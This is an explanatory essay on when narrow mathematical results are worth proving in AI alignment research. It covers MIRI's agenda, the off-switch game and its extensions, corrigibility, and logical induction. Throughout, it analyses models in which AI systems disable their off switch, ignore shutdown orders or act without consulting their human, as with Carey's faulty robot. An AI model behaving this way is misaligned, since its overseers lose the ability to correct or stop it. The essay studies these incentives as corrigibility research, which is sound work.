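# When a narrow formal result is still worth proving in alignment research

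## What narrow formal results are and why their worth is disputed

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Most of it is experiments on trained systems, and a small part is mathematics. In the mathematical work, a researcher takes an informal worry about AI, describes a simplified version of the situation mathematically, and proves something about that version. The proof usually leaves the original worry unresolved, and researchers disagree about whether it is worth the effort even then.

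One worry about a capable AI is that it may resist shutdown, since it cannot finish its task once it stops running. A theorem about this worry can be very small. Suppose a machine earns one point for each hour it works in a ten-hour day. With probability *p*, its operator will press an off button after the fifth hour, and the machine will earn no more points. Before the day starts, the machine can disable the button for a penalty of *c* points. Its average score is 10 − 5*p* if it leaves the button alone and 10 − *c* if it disables it. Disabling the button therefore gives a higher average score exactly when *c* is less than 5*p*. If the chance of a press is one in five, this happens when the penalty is less than one point.

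The proof is complete, but it leaves out almost everything that made the problem worrying. It does not show that a real AI system, trained on text and human feedback, chooses its actions by comparing average scores. It assumes that the machine knows *p* and *c* exactly, and that its designer awarded no points for obeying the button, though the designer could have. The calculation also leaves out the operator's reason for pressing the button. The better-known off-switch game of 2017 makes the machine unsure what its operator wants, and its result is more hopeful.

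### The basic notions

The ten-hour day is a *model*, meaning a mathematical description that keeps a few features of a situation and drops the rest. (A trained AI, such as a language model, is also called a model.) The *assumptions* are what the proof takes as given, such as the one point per hour. A *theorem* is a statement that follows from the assumptions by steps that anyone competent can check. It holds wherever the assumptions hold, but elsewhere it may be false, or true for some other reason.

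An *agent* is whatever makes the choices, in this case the machine. Calling it an agent doesn't imply that it has a mind. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each situation it can face. The machine has a choice in only one situation, so it has just two policies, but a chess program's policy has to cover every position.

A *reward function* assigns a number to what happens at each step. In the example, it gives one point for an hour's work and minus *c* for tampering with the button. *Utility* is a number assigned to a whole outcome, higher for outcomes that rank higher, and in the example it is the day's total. When chance is involved, the usual measure is *expected* utility, the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. An *optimal policy* is one that no other policy beats on a given reward function. Several policies can be optimal at once, as both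 of the machine's are when *c* equals 5*p*.

Whether a policy is optimal depends on the reward function and on how the agent's environment behaves, which in the example means the chance *p* that the operator presses the button. It does not depend on how the agent acquired the policy, so a policy can be optimal even if no training process would ever produce it. Much of the later trouble with theorems about AI comes from forgetting this.

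### Narrow, as opposed to wrong

A *narrow formal result* is a proved statement about a simplified model that addresses only part of the worry that prompted it, or a stand-in for that worry. The *motivating worry* is the informal concern that led someone to look for a theorem. The *gap* is the difference between what the theorem establishes and what would have to be true to settle that worry. In the button example, a point-counting machine stands in for a capable AI, and the gap is very large.

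Critics of a narrow result can accept that it is true and still object to its limited reach. This objection differs from finding a broken step in a proof, which forces the authors to repair or withdraw the claim.

A narrow formal result also differs from an informal argument. "A system cannot finish its task once it is off, so it will try to stay on" applies much more broadly than the button theorem, since it is about the systems people worry about. But nobody can list everything it assumes, and two readers may accept it for incompatible reasons. The theorem makes explicit a condition that the informal argument leaves unstated, namely that the system must gain more by staying on than it loses by preventing the shutdown.

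A full safety guarantee is at the other end. It is a theorem whose assumptions hold for the deployed system and whose conclusion is that the system is safe in the sense people care about. Resolution, a nonprofit launched in 2026 by researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the research group Timaeus, describes proving a system safe before building it as the ideal, but expects to settle for much less. Its founders aim instead for *asymptotic* guarantees, which establish that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if quantities such as training time and data are large enough. They note that such theorems exist for some learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Their guarantees would still be narrow results, because they would rest on assumptions about the training process that real training may not meet. The founders plan to use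 experiments to bring practice closer to those assumptions, and hope to gain confidence "even if the hypotheses of the theorems don't strictly hold".

### The two views

People who value narrow theorems point out that those arguing about agents, goals and shutdown use the same words to mean different things. To prove anything, a researcher has to choose a definition and keep to it, and sometimes choosing the definition is the discovery. Alex Altair, in *Agent foundations*, compares the field to the theory of computation, because once mathematicians had a definition that captured computation, they could make progress on important questions without checking each step against reality. A theorem that doesn't settle the worry can also show where to look next. For example, the button theorem shows a designer that the ratio between the cost of tampering and the points at stake matters, and an experimenter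 could vary both.

Critics accept that the theorem is true but question whether it is worth proving. Few people can do this work well, and the months they spend on a point-counting machine could go to studying systems that exist. Others may also overstate the result. Someone writes that mathematicians have proved that AI will resist shutdown, and a reader who never saw the assumptions believes that this broader claim has been proved. On this view, a narrow theorem can do more harm than having none, because readers could more easily see that the informal argument was open to doubt.

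Both sides could be right about the same theorem, which is partly why the dispute has lasted as long as it has.

### From MIRI's agenda to experiments on trained systems

Much of the formal work began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, its original aim in 2000 was to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders, came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 it concentrated on *agent foundations*, the search for mathematical accounts of agency, reasoning and decision-making that do not depend on any particular AI design.

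MIRI's first research agenda appeared in 2014. Its researchers wanted to describe reasoners that are part of the world they reason about, are smaller than it, and have to reason about themselves. Textbook models usually put the agent outside its environment, like a player looking down at a board. The results included logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and theorems on when programs will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

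In a 2018 update, MIRI explained that the purpose of this work was "deconfusion", which Nate Soares, then MIRI's head, described roughly as making it possible to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. Solutions to these problems would not directly tell anyone how to build a safe AI. In the same update, MIRI also reported a second line of work, under way since 2017, in which researchers built software to test their intuitions. This work was attractive partly because good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute, whereas the older work needed a rather unusual kind of mathematician.

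According to MIRI, Soares wrote in December 2020 that the software push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. His judgment was about this engineering-heavy programme, not the theorems. Still, MIRI thought the whole field, itself included, had made little progress relative to what the problem required. In 2023 it put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI (2024) announced in June that its Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave to work independently, and MIRI's *Research* page now gives the institute's focus as halting the development of increasingly general AI.

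The rest of the field had meanwhile turned to experiments. Researchers could now test large language models, and the companies selling these models needed methods that worked on them. The most important method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a system according to people's judgements of its answers. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey, counts more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense" working on the general approach of adjusting trained systems through their outputs.

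### Who does formal alignment work now

The same survey lists nine agendas under theory. Its staff estimates are rough because the reviewers say they are non-specialists in almost everything it covers and spent about two hours on each entry.

| Agenda | What its researchers try to establish | Some of the people | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Definitions of agency and optimisation; necessary conditions and impossibility results for aligned systems | Abram Demski, Alex Altair, Sam Eisenstat | none given |
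| Tiling agents | How a system could modify itself and keep its goals | Abram Demski | 1–10 |
| High-actuation spaces | How to infer a system's goals whatever hardware or substrate it runs on | Sahil K, Matt Farr | 1–10 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | That a safety process works in the limit of enough data and training | Geoffrey Irving, Jacob Pfau | 5–10 |
| Heuristic explanations | Formal explanations of a network that predict rare, extreme behaviour | Jacob Hilton, Mark Xu | 1–10 |
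| Behaviour alignment theory | Under what conditions powerful agents seek power, and how to change that | Elliott Thornley, Michael K. Cohen | 1–10 |
| Other corrigibility | What stands in the way of systems that reliably accept correction | Jeremy Gillen | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions | How different minds form concepts, and when these translate | John Wentworth, David Lorell | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | What it means, mathematically, for two agents to be aligned | Vanessa Kosoy | 3 |

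The eight estimates add up to between 14 and 73 people, excluding agent foundations. Even the top of that range is about a seventh of the figure for a single experimental approach. The counts on the survey's companion page, Shallow Review's *Theory* page, add up to 65 papers for the nine agendas, including essays and forum posts that contain no proofs.

Resolution may change these proportions. In *Import AI 461*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, welcomed it in June under its first name, Sequent, arguing that the world needs better alignment techniques before AI systems start building large parts of their successors. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years and an initial $100–150 million, for a mixture of theory and experiment in which AI systems do much of the labour. Its founders acknowledge in their launch post that no existing theory nonprofit has yet affected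 how deep learning works at the largest scale. They nevertheless hold that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" for deciding which automated research to pursue. In the same post they call their own future proofs "toy", so an experiment could always add to the confidence a proof gives.

The older tradition also continues there. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that he, Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni will carry on in the spirit of the MIRI group.

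### Four arguments for the research, and what a single theorem can do for each

Supporters of this work have sometimes meant different things by calling it useful. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) distinguishes four arguments for MIRI's programme, which is also called "highly reliable agent designs". It draws on published and informal literature and on consultation with people who had taken positions, and it labels the arguments incidental utility, deconfusion, precise specification and prediction. The last three include the strong claim that this research matters more than any other kind of safety work and that alignment is hopeless without it. Defending that claim also requires believing that safety research on machine learning is unlikely to succeed. Someone deciding whether to spend three months on one theorem doesn't need to accept such a strong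 claim.

The incidental utility argument claims only that the research produces something of value for safety, whatever the merits of other work. Wei Dai, for example, has defended decision theory as a way to understand failures that flawed decision procedures in an AI could cause. A narrow theorem can be enough to support this argument, because showing one such failure in a simple model is already a contribution. But as Rice and Manheim observe, the argument doesn't help decide how to divide resources between agendas. Dai has also given a reason to doubt even this modest claim, which is that the research might advance AI capabilities. He stopped doing decision theory partly for that reason.

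The deconfusion argument holds that people must become less confused about agency before they can hope to align an advanced AI. It does not require a finished theory, so a single theorem could help by clarifying a single concept. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that most of the benefit would come from stating problems precisely enough for people to see that they are open, and that the complicated parts of any solution would not apply to real AIs. This is close to a defence of narrow results. Richard Ngo has replied that experimental work also removes confusion, and Rohin Shah has objected that an imprecise theory is too many inferential steps from a real system to be useful. A narrow theorem cannot show that alignment is hopeless without deconfusion, because that is a claim about all the alternatives.

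Precise specification is much more demanding. The goal is a theory of rationality exact enough for people to build an aligned agent from the ground up, and Demski has said he expects this to become possible at some point. The claim is that the theory lets us understand at least one advanced AI, so one worked example would prove it. But the example has to be an advanced AI, and a narrow result concerns a simplified model. At best, the result supplies a component, which is worth having only if others can build on it. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise when it can support two or more further levels of abstraction, and Shah doubts that MIRI's theories ever will. Daniel Dewey, who assessed the programme for the funder Open Philanthropy, pointed to AIXI and Solomonoff induction, mathematical ideals of an agent and of a predictor, as closely related work that does not seem to have been applicable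 to real AI systems.

Under the prediction argument, the goal is a theory that can roughly predict what any agent will do, including an opaque neural network. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made this argument, though Wentworth does. Because the claim covers every system, no number of theorems about particular simple agents could establish it, but one well-chosen counterexample can damage it. Alan Turing provided something like this in 1936, when he proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether the program will ever stop. Exact prediction of arbitrary agents is therefore impossible. This does not rule out Wentworth's aim, which he compares to statistical mechanics, where it is practical to predict the behaviour of a gas without following each molecule.

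## The gap between a theorem and the worry behind it

The machine in the ten-hour day disabled its button because a press could only lower its score. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that can also learn from a press. The robot works for a human without knowing exactly what she wants, and her decision to switch it off is evidence about that. The theorem, published in conference proceedings in 2017, is short enough to check by hand. Other researchers have since changed its assumptions one by one, so we know a good deal about the gap between it and the worry about shutdown.

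### The game and its theorem

The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering one action, whose value to the human is a number *U*, positive if the action would benefit her and negative if it would harm her. She knows *U*, but the robot knows only how probable each value is. The robot wants whatever is best for her on average.

The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human (for example, by disabling the off switch), which yields *U*. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and waiting for her answer. She then either allows the action, which yields *U*, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

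In this model, a *rational* human lets the robot go ahead exactly when *U* is zero or more. The theorem is that, with a rational human, deferring is never worse on average than the better of the other two moves. If the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad, deferring is strictly better.

The proof compares the robot's moves for each possible value of *U*. Acting yields *U*, switching off yields 0, and deferring yields the larger of the two, because the human picks the better option. Deferring therefore does at least as well as either alternative for every value of *U*, and so does at least as well on average. It does better than acting when *U* is negative and better than switching off when *U* is positive, so if *U* could be either, deferring is better on average than both alternatives.

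Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off yields 0. Deferring to the human yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the human stops the robot in the bad case.

The gain depends on the connection between her decision and *U*. If she pressed the switch on the toss of a coin, waiting would yield half of −2, or −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a press to a lightning strike. They say an earlier model by Nate Soares and others could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Their robot has a positive reason to leave the switch alone.

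### A human who makes mistakes

If the human errs with probability *e*, she sometimes blocks a good action and sometimes approves a bad one. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) recasts the game in much this way, with one probability for the robot's belief and another for the human's rationality. Deferring now yields 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e*, which comes to 6 − 14*e*. That falls to 0 at *e* = 3/7, so the robot would stop deferring only if the human were wrong more than about 43% of the time, and it would then switch itself off rather than act.

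The table shows what changes as the robot becomes more confident. It keeps the values +10 and −20 and varies only the probability that the action is good.

| Probability that the action is good | Acting yields | Deferring yields | Robot stops deferring when *e* exceeds | What it does then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 18% | Bypasses the human |
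| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% | Bypasses the human |
| 1 | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | 0% | Bypasses the human |

If a robot is certain that an action is worth +10 to a human, it gains nothing by letting her veto the action when her judgment is perfect, and it expects to lose value if she can err at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this as a corollary and give an example where not deferring seems right. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. But the car is right to ignore the toddler only because its confidence is justified, and a car with a faulty map would ignore her too if it were just as confident.

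They also work out the incentive to defer for a robot whose belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². It equals *σ*² times a measure of how closely the human's decisions follow *U*, minus the size of *μ* times the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty strengthens the incentive, but a robot made as unsure as possible would be useless. For an imperfect human, they also assume that her mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, following a particular formula. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls both assumptions typically unrealistic and closes this part of the gap with more mathematics, using five statistics to describe the robot's choice for any belief and any pattern of human error.

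### What happens when the assumptions change

The theorem assumes that the robot's uncertainty is of the right kind. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) drops this assumption. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of games that includes the off-switch game. Later papers often call them assistance games.) In one example, the robot can take a safe course worth 1 point or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on the human's preferences. The two possibilities are equally likely, and only the human knows which is true. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and counts the −50 as +54.

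The faulty robot values the risky course at 2 or at 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing the human tells it about her preferences can change its choice, and if she orders it to shut down, it carries on. The loss of 50 happens in 5% of games, which lowers her average score by 2.5 points. Since she never gains more than 2 in a game, her average is negative whatever strategy she follows. Carey then supposes that the robot has a hard-coded rule to obey the shutdown order. This raises her average to 0.9, but the problem returns if the robot can avoid the point at which the button works.

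This does not refute the theorem, which requires the robot's beliefs about the human's preferences to be correct. Carey answers the objection that any safety method fails if someone implements it wrongly. He argues that a shutdown button is meant for when everything else has gone wrong, so it should not depend on the rest of the system being free of errors. He would prefer a small shutdown module that programmers could verify separately, in a robot with no incentive to remove it.

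Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, left the robot's goals correct and the human rational, and changed only what each of them knows. In their main example, the human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1 or version 2 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The robot has code written for one of the versions, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

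| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks first, the human can do no better than to approve on version 2 and refuse on version 1, which yields 1 point on average. But suppose the robot runs version-1 code without asking and asks only when it has version-2 code. When it asks, she can infer that it has version-2 code. She again approves only on version 2, and the average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4, or 7/4. In the best joint plan, therefore, the robot sometimes acts without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational.

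In a variant of this game, giving the human more information about her own computer makes the robot ask her less often. More hopefully, if she knows everything the robot knows, always deferring to her is among the best plans, even if neither of them knows the full situation. But people worry about shutdown mainly because a capable AI might know a great deal that they don't.

The original game also lasts only one round, and there is no penalty for asking the human. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) extend it to a hundred rounds with two possible actions. If the human responds to the first proposal by telling the robot to shut off, the robot learns that this action is bad. But the other action might be good for the remaining 99 rounds, so the robot stays on and proposes it. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", fixes this. If asking her carries a penalty, though,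 the optimal robot will sometimes act without asking.

Robots may also have reasons not to want information. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) starts from the resemblance between the off-switch theorem and an older theorem that free information never leaves a decision-maker foreseeably worse off. The older theorem assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and is certain to update beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and a capable system would presumably know that its own updating might fail. Some decision rules that give extra weight to the worst case also lead an agent to refuse information. A robot that does value information may still mishear the human's answer.

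Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves pointed out that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this as a further condition on the result, so that deference depends partly on what other sources the robot can consult. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask whether robots that would each defer alone still defer together. They may not, because waiting for approval puts both at a disadvantage if each expects that the other might act without consulting anyone.

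### Five kinds of gap

These papers change different things, but the gaps they expose fall into five kinds, which also appear in other alignment theorems. Each kind has a fairly simple test.

| Gap | Test |
|---|---|
| An idealised agent | Does the conclusion survive if the system is a trained one, with some of its beliefs or goals wrong? |
| An idealised human | Does it survive if the person makes mistakes, lacks information or has other things to do? |
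| A stand-in quantity | Could the quantity in the theorem come out well while the thing people care about goes badly? |
| A result in the limit | How much does it promise after an affordable amount of data and time? |
| An existence claim | Does the proof cover the typical case, or does it exhibit one case? |

The off-switch robot is a very idealised agent. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the result applies only to an AI that is already trying to optimise a human's utility, and that building one is a difficult open problem. Neth adds that nothing in the transformer, the design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility. If the mismatch is large enough, the theorem may not be about AI systems at all. Richard Ngo makes roughly this criticism when he says that some formal models describe a different phenomenon.

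The assumption of an idealised human is easier to address, since researchers can measure how often people err and include that rate in the calculation. They can also ask what the robot needs to cope with the human's errors. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a robot that estimates the human's utilities from what she communicates, as a machine-learning system would. If she is less than fully rational, the robot will disable its off switch unless it is uncertain about those utilities. This gives designers a reason to avoid learning methods that produce a single best estimate with no measure of uncertainty.

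Stand-ins are harder to notice because the same word often appears in both the theorem and the worry. In a one-round game, "switch the robot off" and "refuse this action" have the same effect, and the theorem is about refusal. The two differ in Freedman and Gleave's hundred-round game, where the robot respects the refusal but ignores the order to shut off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) separates them from the start by modeling shutdown as a special case of the assistance game in which the human's wish to shut the robot down is a separate part of her message.

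*Corrigible* is another word that covers more than the theorem does. Soares et al. (2015) required a corrigible agent to tolerate being altered or turned off, to avoid deceiving its programmers, and to preserve and repair its safety measures. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) concentrates on shutdown requests and leaves deception and repair out of scope. That is a reasonable way to get a tractable problem, provided nobody later reports a solution to it as a solution to corrigibility, since a robot could leave its off switch alone and still lie about what it was doing.

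The game's payoff is also a stand-in for what the human cares about. In the file example, the robot bypasses the human because doing so earns her a higher payoff, which does not seem like misbehaviour. Garber and colleagues reply that the payoff may not capture everything she cares about, and that when it doesn't, a robot that avoids shutdown to maximise it is a concern.

Unlike the off-switch theorem, a related result by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong is about behaviour in the limit. They showed in 2016 that some learning algorithms can still learn the optimal policy when people interrupt them, if the interruptions are not too frequent. The guarantee covers what the system eventually learns, not how it behaves in its first year, when its operators may most need to interrupt it. Resolution's asymptotic guarantees will raise the same question about early behaviour.

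Even in the limit, a result can fall short of what one would hope. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers a system that infers a person's goal from what she does. The system can remain uncertain even as she becomes perfectly rational, because the same action can be best for two different goals. Suppose an action is the single best one under the first goal but ties with one other for best under the second. If the system starts with even odds and sees a perfectly rational person take that action, it will assign the first goal a probability of two-thirds.

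Critics' existence claims also need careful reading. Several of the surprising results in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* begin "There is a game such that", and a single example is enough to prove such a statement. The example refutes the claim that a better-informed human always makes the robot defer more, but it doesn't show that information usually has the opposite effect. Garber and colleagues ask whether their examples are "natural", meaning whether such situations arise often in the real world. Carey's sign error is also a constructed case. Neth also makes an existence claim when he argues that any chance of faulty updating leads to some situation in which the robot should refuse information. His argument leaves open how often a robot would meet that situation.

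### When a false assumption is harmless

Every model assumes something false, so finding a false assumption isn't much of an objection by itself. In a forum discussion of safety theorems, one participant imagined a proof that a piece of software is corrigible, assuming the world obeys Newtonian physics. The participant thought such a proof could be strong evidence, depending on the details, even though the world doesn't obey Newtonian physics.

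A proof that software cannot defeat its off switch might assume Newton's laws. It would presumably use physics only to describe ordinary objects such as people, switches and cables, and for these the laws are wrong by amounts far too small to turn an obedient system into a disobedient one. The details could still matter. If the proof checked every action open to the software under that assumption, it would miss any action that relied on a quantum effect. Leaving out a possible action is a much worse error than getting a quantity slightly wrong.

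Another participant described a safety proof that fails because of something that looks just as minor. The proof treats training as a smooth process, but real training moves in small jumps. The approximation may be excellent until the path divides, where one jump lands on the wrong side and training continues towards a different system from the one in the proof.

The off-switch game lets us quantify the difference. The theorem assumes that the robot receives the human's true judgement, which in practice will be slightly false. In the worked example, deferring leads by 6 points and each percentage point of error reduces that lead by 0.14, so the assumption can fail badly before the conclusion does. In an example from Neth, the lead is much smaller. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. The booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to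 90, so Rob is 90% sure that she would like it. Booking without asking yields 40 on average, and asking first yields 40.5.

Suppose now that Rob mishears a small share of her answers, taking yes for no or no for yes. Each percentage point of misheard answers reduces the advantage of asking by 0.41, so the advantage of 0.5 is gone once Rob mishears about one answer in eighty. Beyond that, Rob does better to book without asking. The theorem and its assumption are the same as in the worked example, but here a failure of little more than one per cent reverses the conclusion. To judge how much a false assumption matters, one has to know how large the conclusion's margin is and how quickly the error reduces it, and the statement that deferring is better includes neither number.

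A theorem can include a tolerance for error. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) replaces the single reward with five, including one for deferring and one for keeping the off switch usable, and ranks them so that the task never outweighs safety. The guarantee for systems that act over many steps allows for small errors in learning these rewards and in planning. Someone applying it still has to find out how large the errors are, but knows what to measure. When a theorem has no such tolerance, its failure may be the reason to prove a better one, as happened with the off-switch game.

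The system's behavior after the conclusion fails also matters. The robot that was 60% sure of a good action switches itself off when its human becomes too unreliable, which is inconvenient but probably safe. Freedman and Gleave found that their disobedient robots typically paused or waited for more information, and were unlikely to carry out the action the human had rejected. Carey's faulty robot goes ahead. His sign error may be a single character in the code, but it changes the value of the worst outcome by 104 points and removes the uncertainty that would have let the human correct the robot.

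## Deconfusion: what a proof can make clear

A theorem that falls well short of resolving the worry that motivated it may still help people think more clearly about that worry. Nate Soares made this case for MIRI in 2018. He called the goal deconfusion, meaning an end to "continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". People do this accidentally because they usually don't know that they are confused.

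His main example is infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. He thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty, without Georg Cantor's talent, he was no longer confused, because he had learned concepts that later mathematicians had worked hard to produce. So one person can become less confused and pass the result on. Michael Faraday had many correct intuitions about electromagnetism but could convey them only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read those pages and expressed their content in three lines.

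Soares's example from his own field is how people talked about AI risk in 1998. They objected that intelligence is an incoherent concept, that the economy is already superintelligent, or that anyone could just unplug the machine, and the conversations went in circles. By 2018, he wrote, a fourteen-year-old could skip all this by reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. But Bostrom argues mostly in prose, so the example supports careful thinking in general more than it supports proving theorems.

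### From confusion to theorems

Deconfusion is a reason to prove theorems only if confused concepts lead to bad plans, stating and proving something exposes the confusion, and the resulting clarity lasts even if the theorem never applies to a real system.

Soares argues that confused concepts lead to bad plans because the technology would be so powerful. The more optimization an AI can apply to the world, the more precisely people have to aim it, and he suspected that existing concepts of "optimization" and "aiming" were too vague for this even when used carefully. Part of his evidence was that he couldn't explain either word without risking nonsense. His own example of Faraday suggests an objection, since Faraday got a long way on intuitions that nobody had formalized. But Faraday could repeat an experiment that went wrong, and the need for precise aim is most plausible where a first mistake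 can't be undone. Soares concedes that people could build a powerful AI without clear concepts, since evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything. This worries him, because people might learn to build such a system before they know how to aim it.

There is some evidence that formal methods change how people think. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, discuss research on simple statistical formulas, beginning with studies that the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed in 1954. In a typical study, counsellors predicted students' grades after interviewing each student for 45 minutes. They also had the student's school grades, several aptitude test results and a personal statement. A formula that used only the school grades and one test was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counsellors.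 Dutilh Novaes and Reck think that formulas help because applying them is mechanical, which keeps misleading habits of thought from interfering. Checking a proof is mechanical in the same way, so it catches steps that feel right but don't follow.

But Meehl's formulas came from data about real outcomes, and anyone could compare their predictions with what happened next. Researchers have no such data for checking whether a definition of "agent" captures what worried people about agents, so a confused researcher can write a confused definition and then prove correct theorems about it.

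The example of infinity suggests that the clarity can last. Cantor's concepts still keep people from talking nonsense about infinity, even though nobody has ever had an infinite collection of objects. But people may end up clear only about the model. Soares admitted that, for the time being, the case for MIRI's deconfusion rested mostly on abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a field has become less confused or has just become used to its own definitions.

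A researcher may come to understand a concept better by defining it, by trying to prove something about the definition, or, if the proof succeeds, from the theorem itself. Logical induction, which Soares lists as part of MIRI's conceptual progress, is a good example for distinguishing these three sources of clarity.

### Pricing a digit of pi

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) asked how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Mathematicians do this informally when they call the Riemann hypothesis probably true, but standard probability theory doesn't allow it. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let B be "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7". If B is true, then in standard logic every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a reasoner who follows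 the rule must be as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2. If B is false, similar reasoning gives it a probability of zero. To follow the rule, the reasoner must therefore already know whether the digit is a 7.

This matters for alignment because modeling an AI as a perfect probabilistic reasoner means assuming that it knows the output of every program, including its own. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a model of a reasoner that has to think about itself in limited time.

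"Logical Induction" describes an imaginary, slow theorem prover that publishes proofs day by day. Each day, a reasoner posts a price for every statement in some formal language. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents expresses a probability of 10%.

*Traders* are programs that read the prices and place orders to buy or sell. They must be efficient, meaning that the time they take to compute their orders for day *n* may grow only as a polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. A trader can profit without estimating whether any statement is true. If a statement costs 40 cents and its negation costs 45 cents, a trader can buy both for 85 cents and hold shares worth a dollar whichever is true.

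Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares before the truth is known by considering every way of labelling statements true or false that fits what the prover has published so far. A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, across all days and all such labellings, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. Suppose a share in "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the prover publishes a proof on day 10. Before then, the shares might be worthless, so the trader could have lost at most $4.50. From day 10 on, each share is certainly worth a dollar. By day 100 the trader is $50 ahead, and it gains another 50 cents every day after that.

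A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. The main theorem is that for any theorem prover, there is a program that computes a logical inductor. Very roughly, Garrabrant and colleagues prove this by finding prices at which a given trader would place no orders. They then combine the efficient traders into one large trader, which includes more of them each day, and set prices at which it would place no orders.

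A series of statements could each claim that some very distant digit of pi is a 7. The statements are easy to write down, but the positions grow so quickly that the prover falls further and further behind. If the reasoner kept pricing these statements at 5 cents, a trader could buy one share in each of a hundred of them for $5 and expect to collect about $10, since roughly one digit in ten should be a 7. If the trader waits for old shares to pay out before buying more, it never has much at stake, and its profit grows without limit. A logical inductor therefore can't keep the price at 5 cents, or at 15 cents, where another trader would profit by selling. The prices of successive statements have to approach 10 cents, long before anyone computes the digits. When the prover reaches a digit, the price of that statement moves to zero or a dollar.

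All this assumes that no efficient method can pick out positions where 7s are more common. If one existed, some trader would use it, and the prices would come to reflect it.

A logical inductor can also learn a pattern that nobody has proved. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no general proof of this exists. The statement that it does so on input *n* is easy to write but takes a very long time to check. The inductor still learns to give that statement a high probability by day *n*. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

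### Which part needed the proof

Writing the definition cleared up a good deal by itself, and a reader can see why without following a proof. An older standard for rational belief requires that nobody be able to construct a set of bets guaranteed to take the reasoner's money. But anyone who knows one theorem that the reasoner doesn't know can construct such bets, so only an all-knowing reasoner meets the standard. Garrabrant and colleagues kept the idea but restricted it to bets that an efficient program could find.

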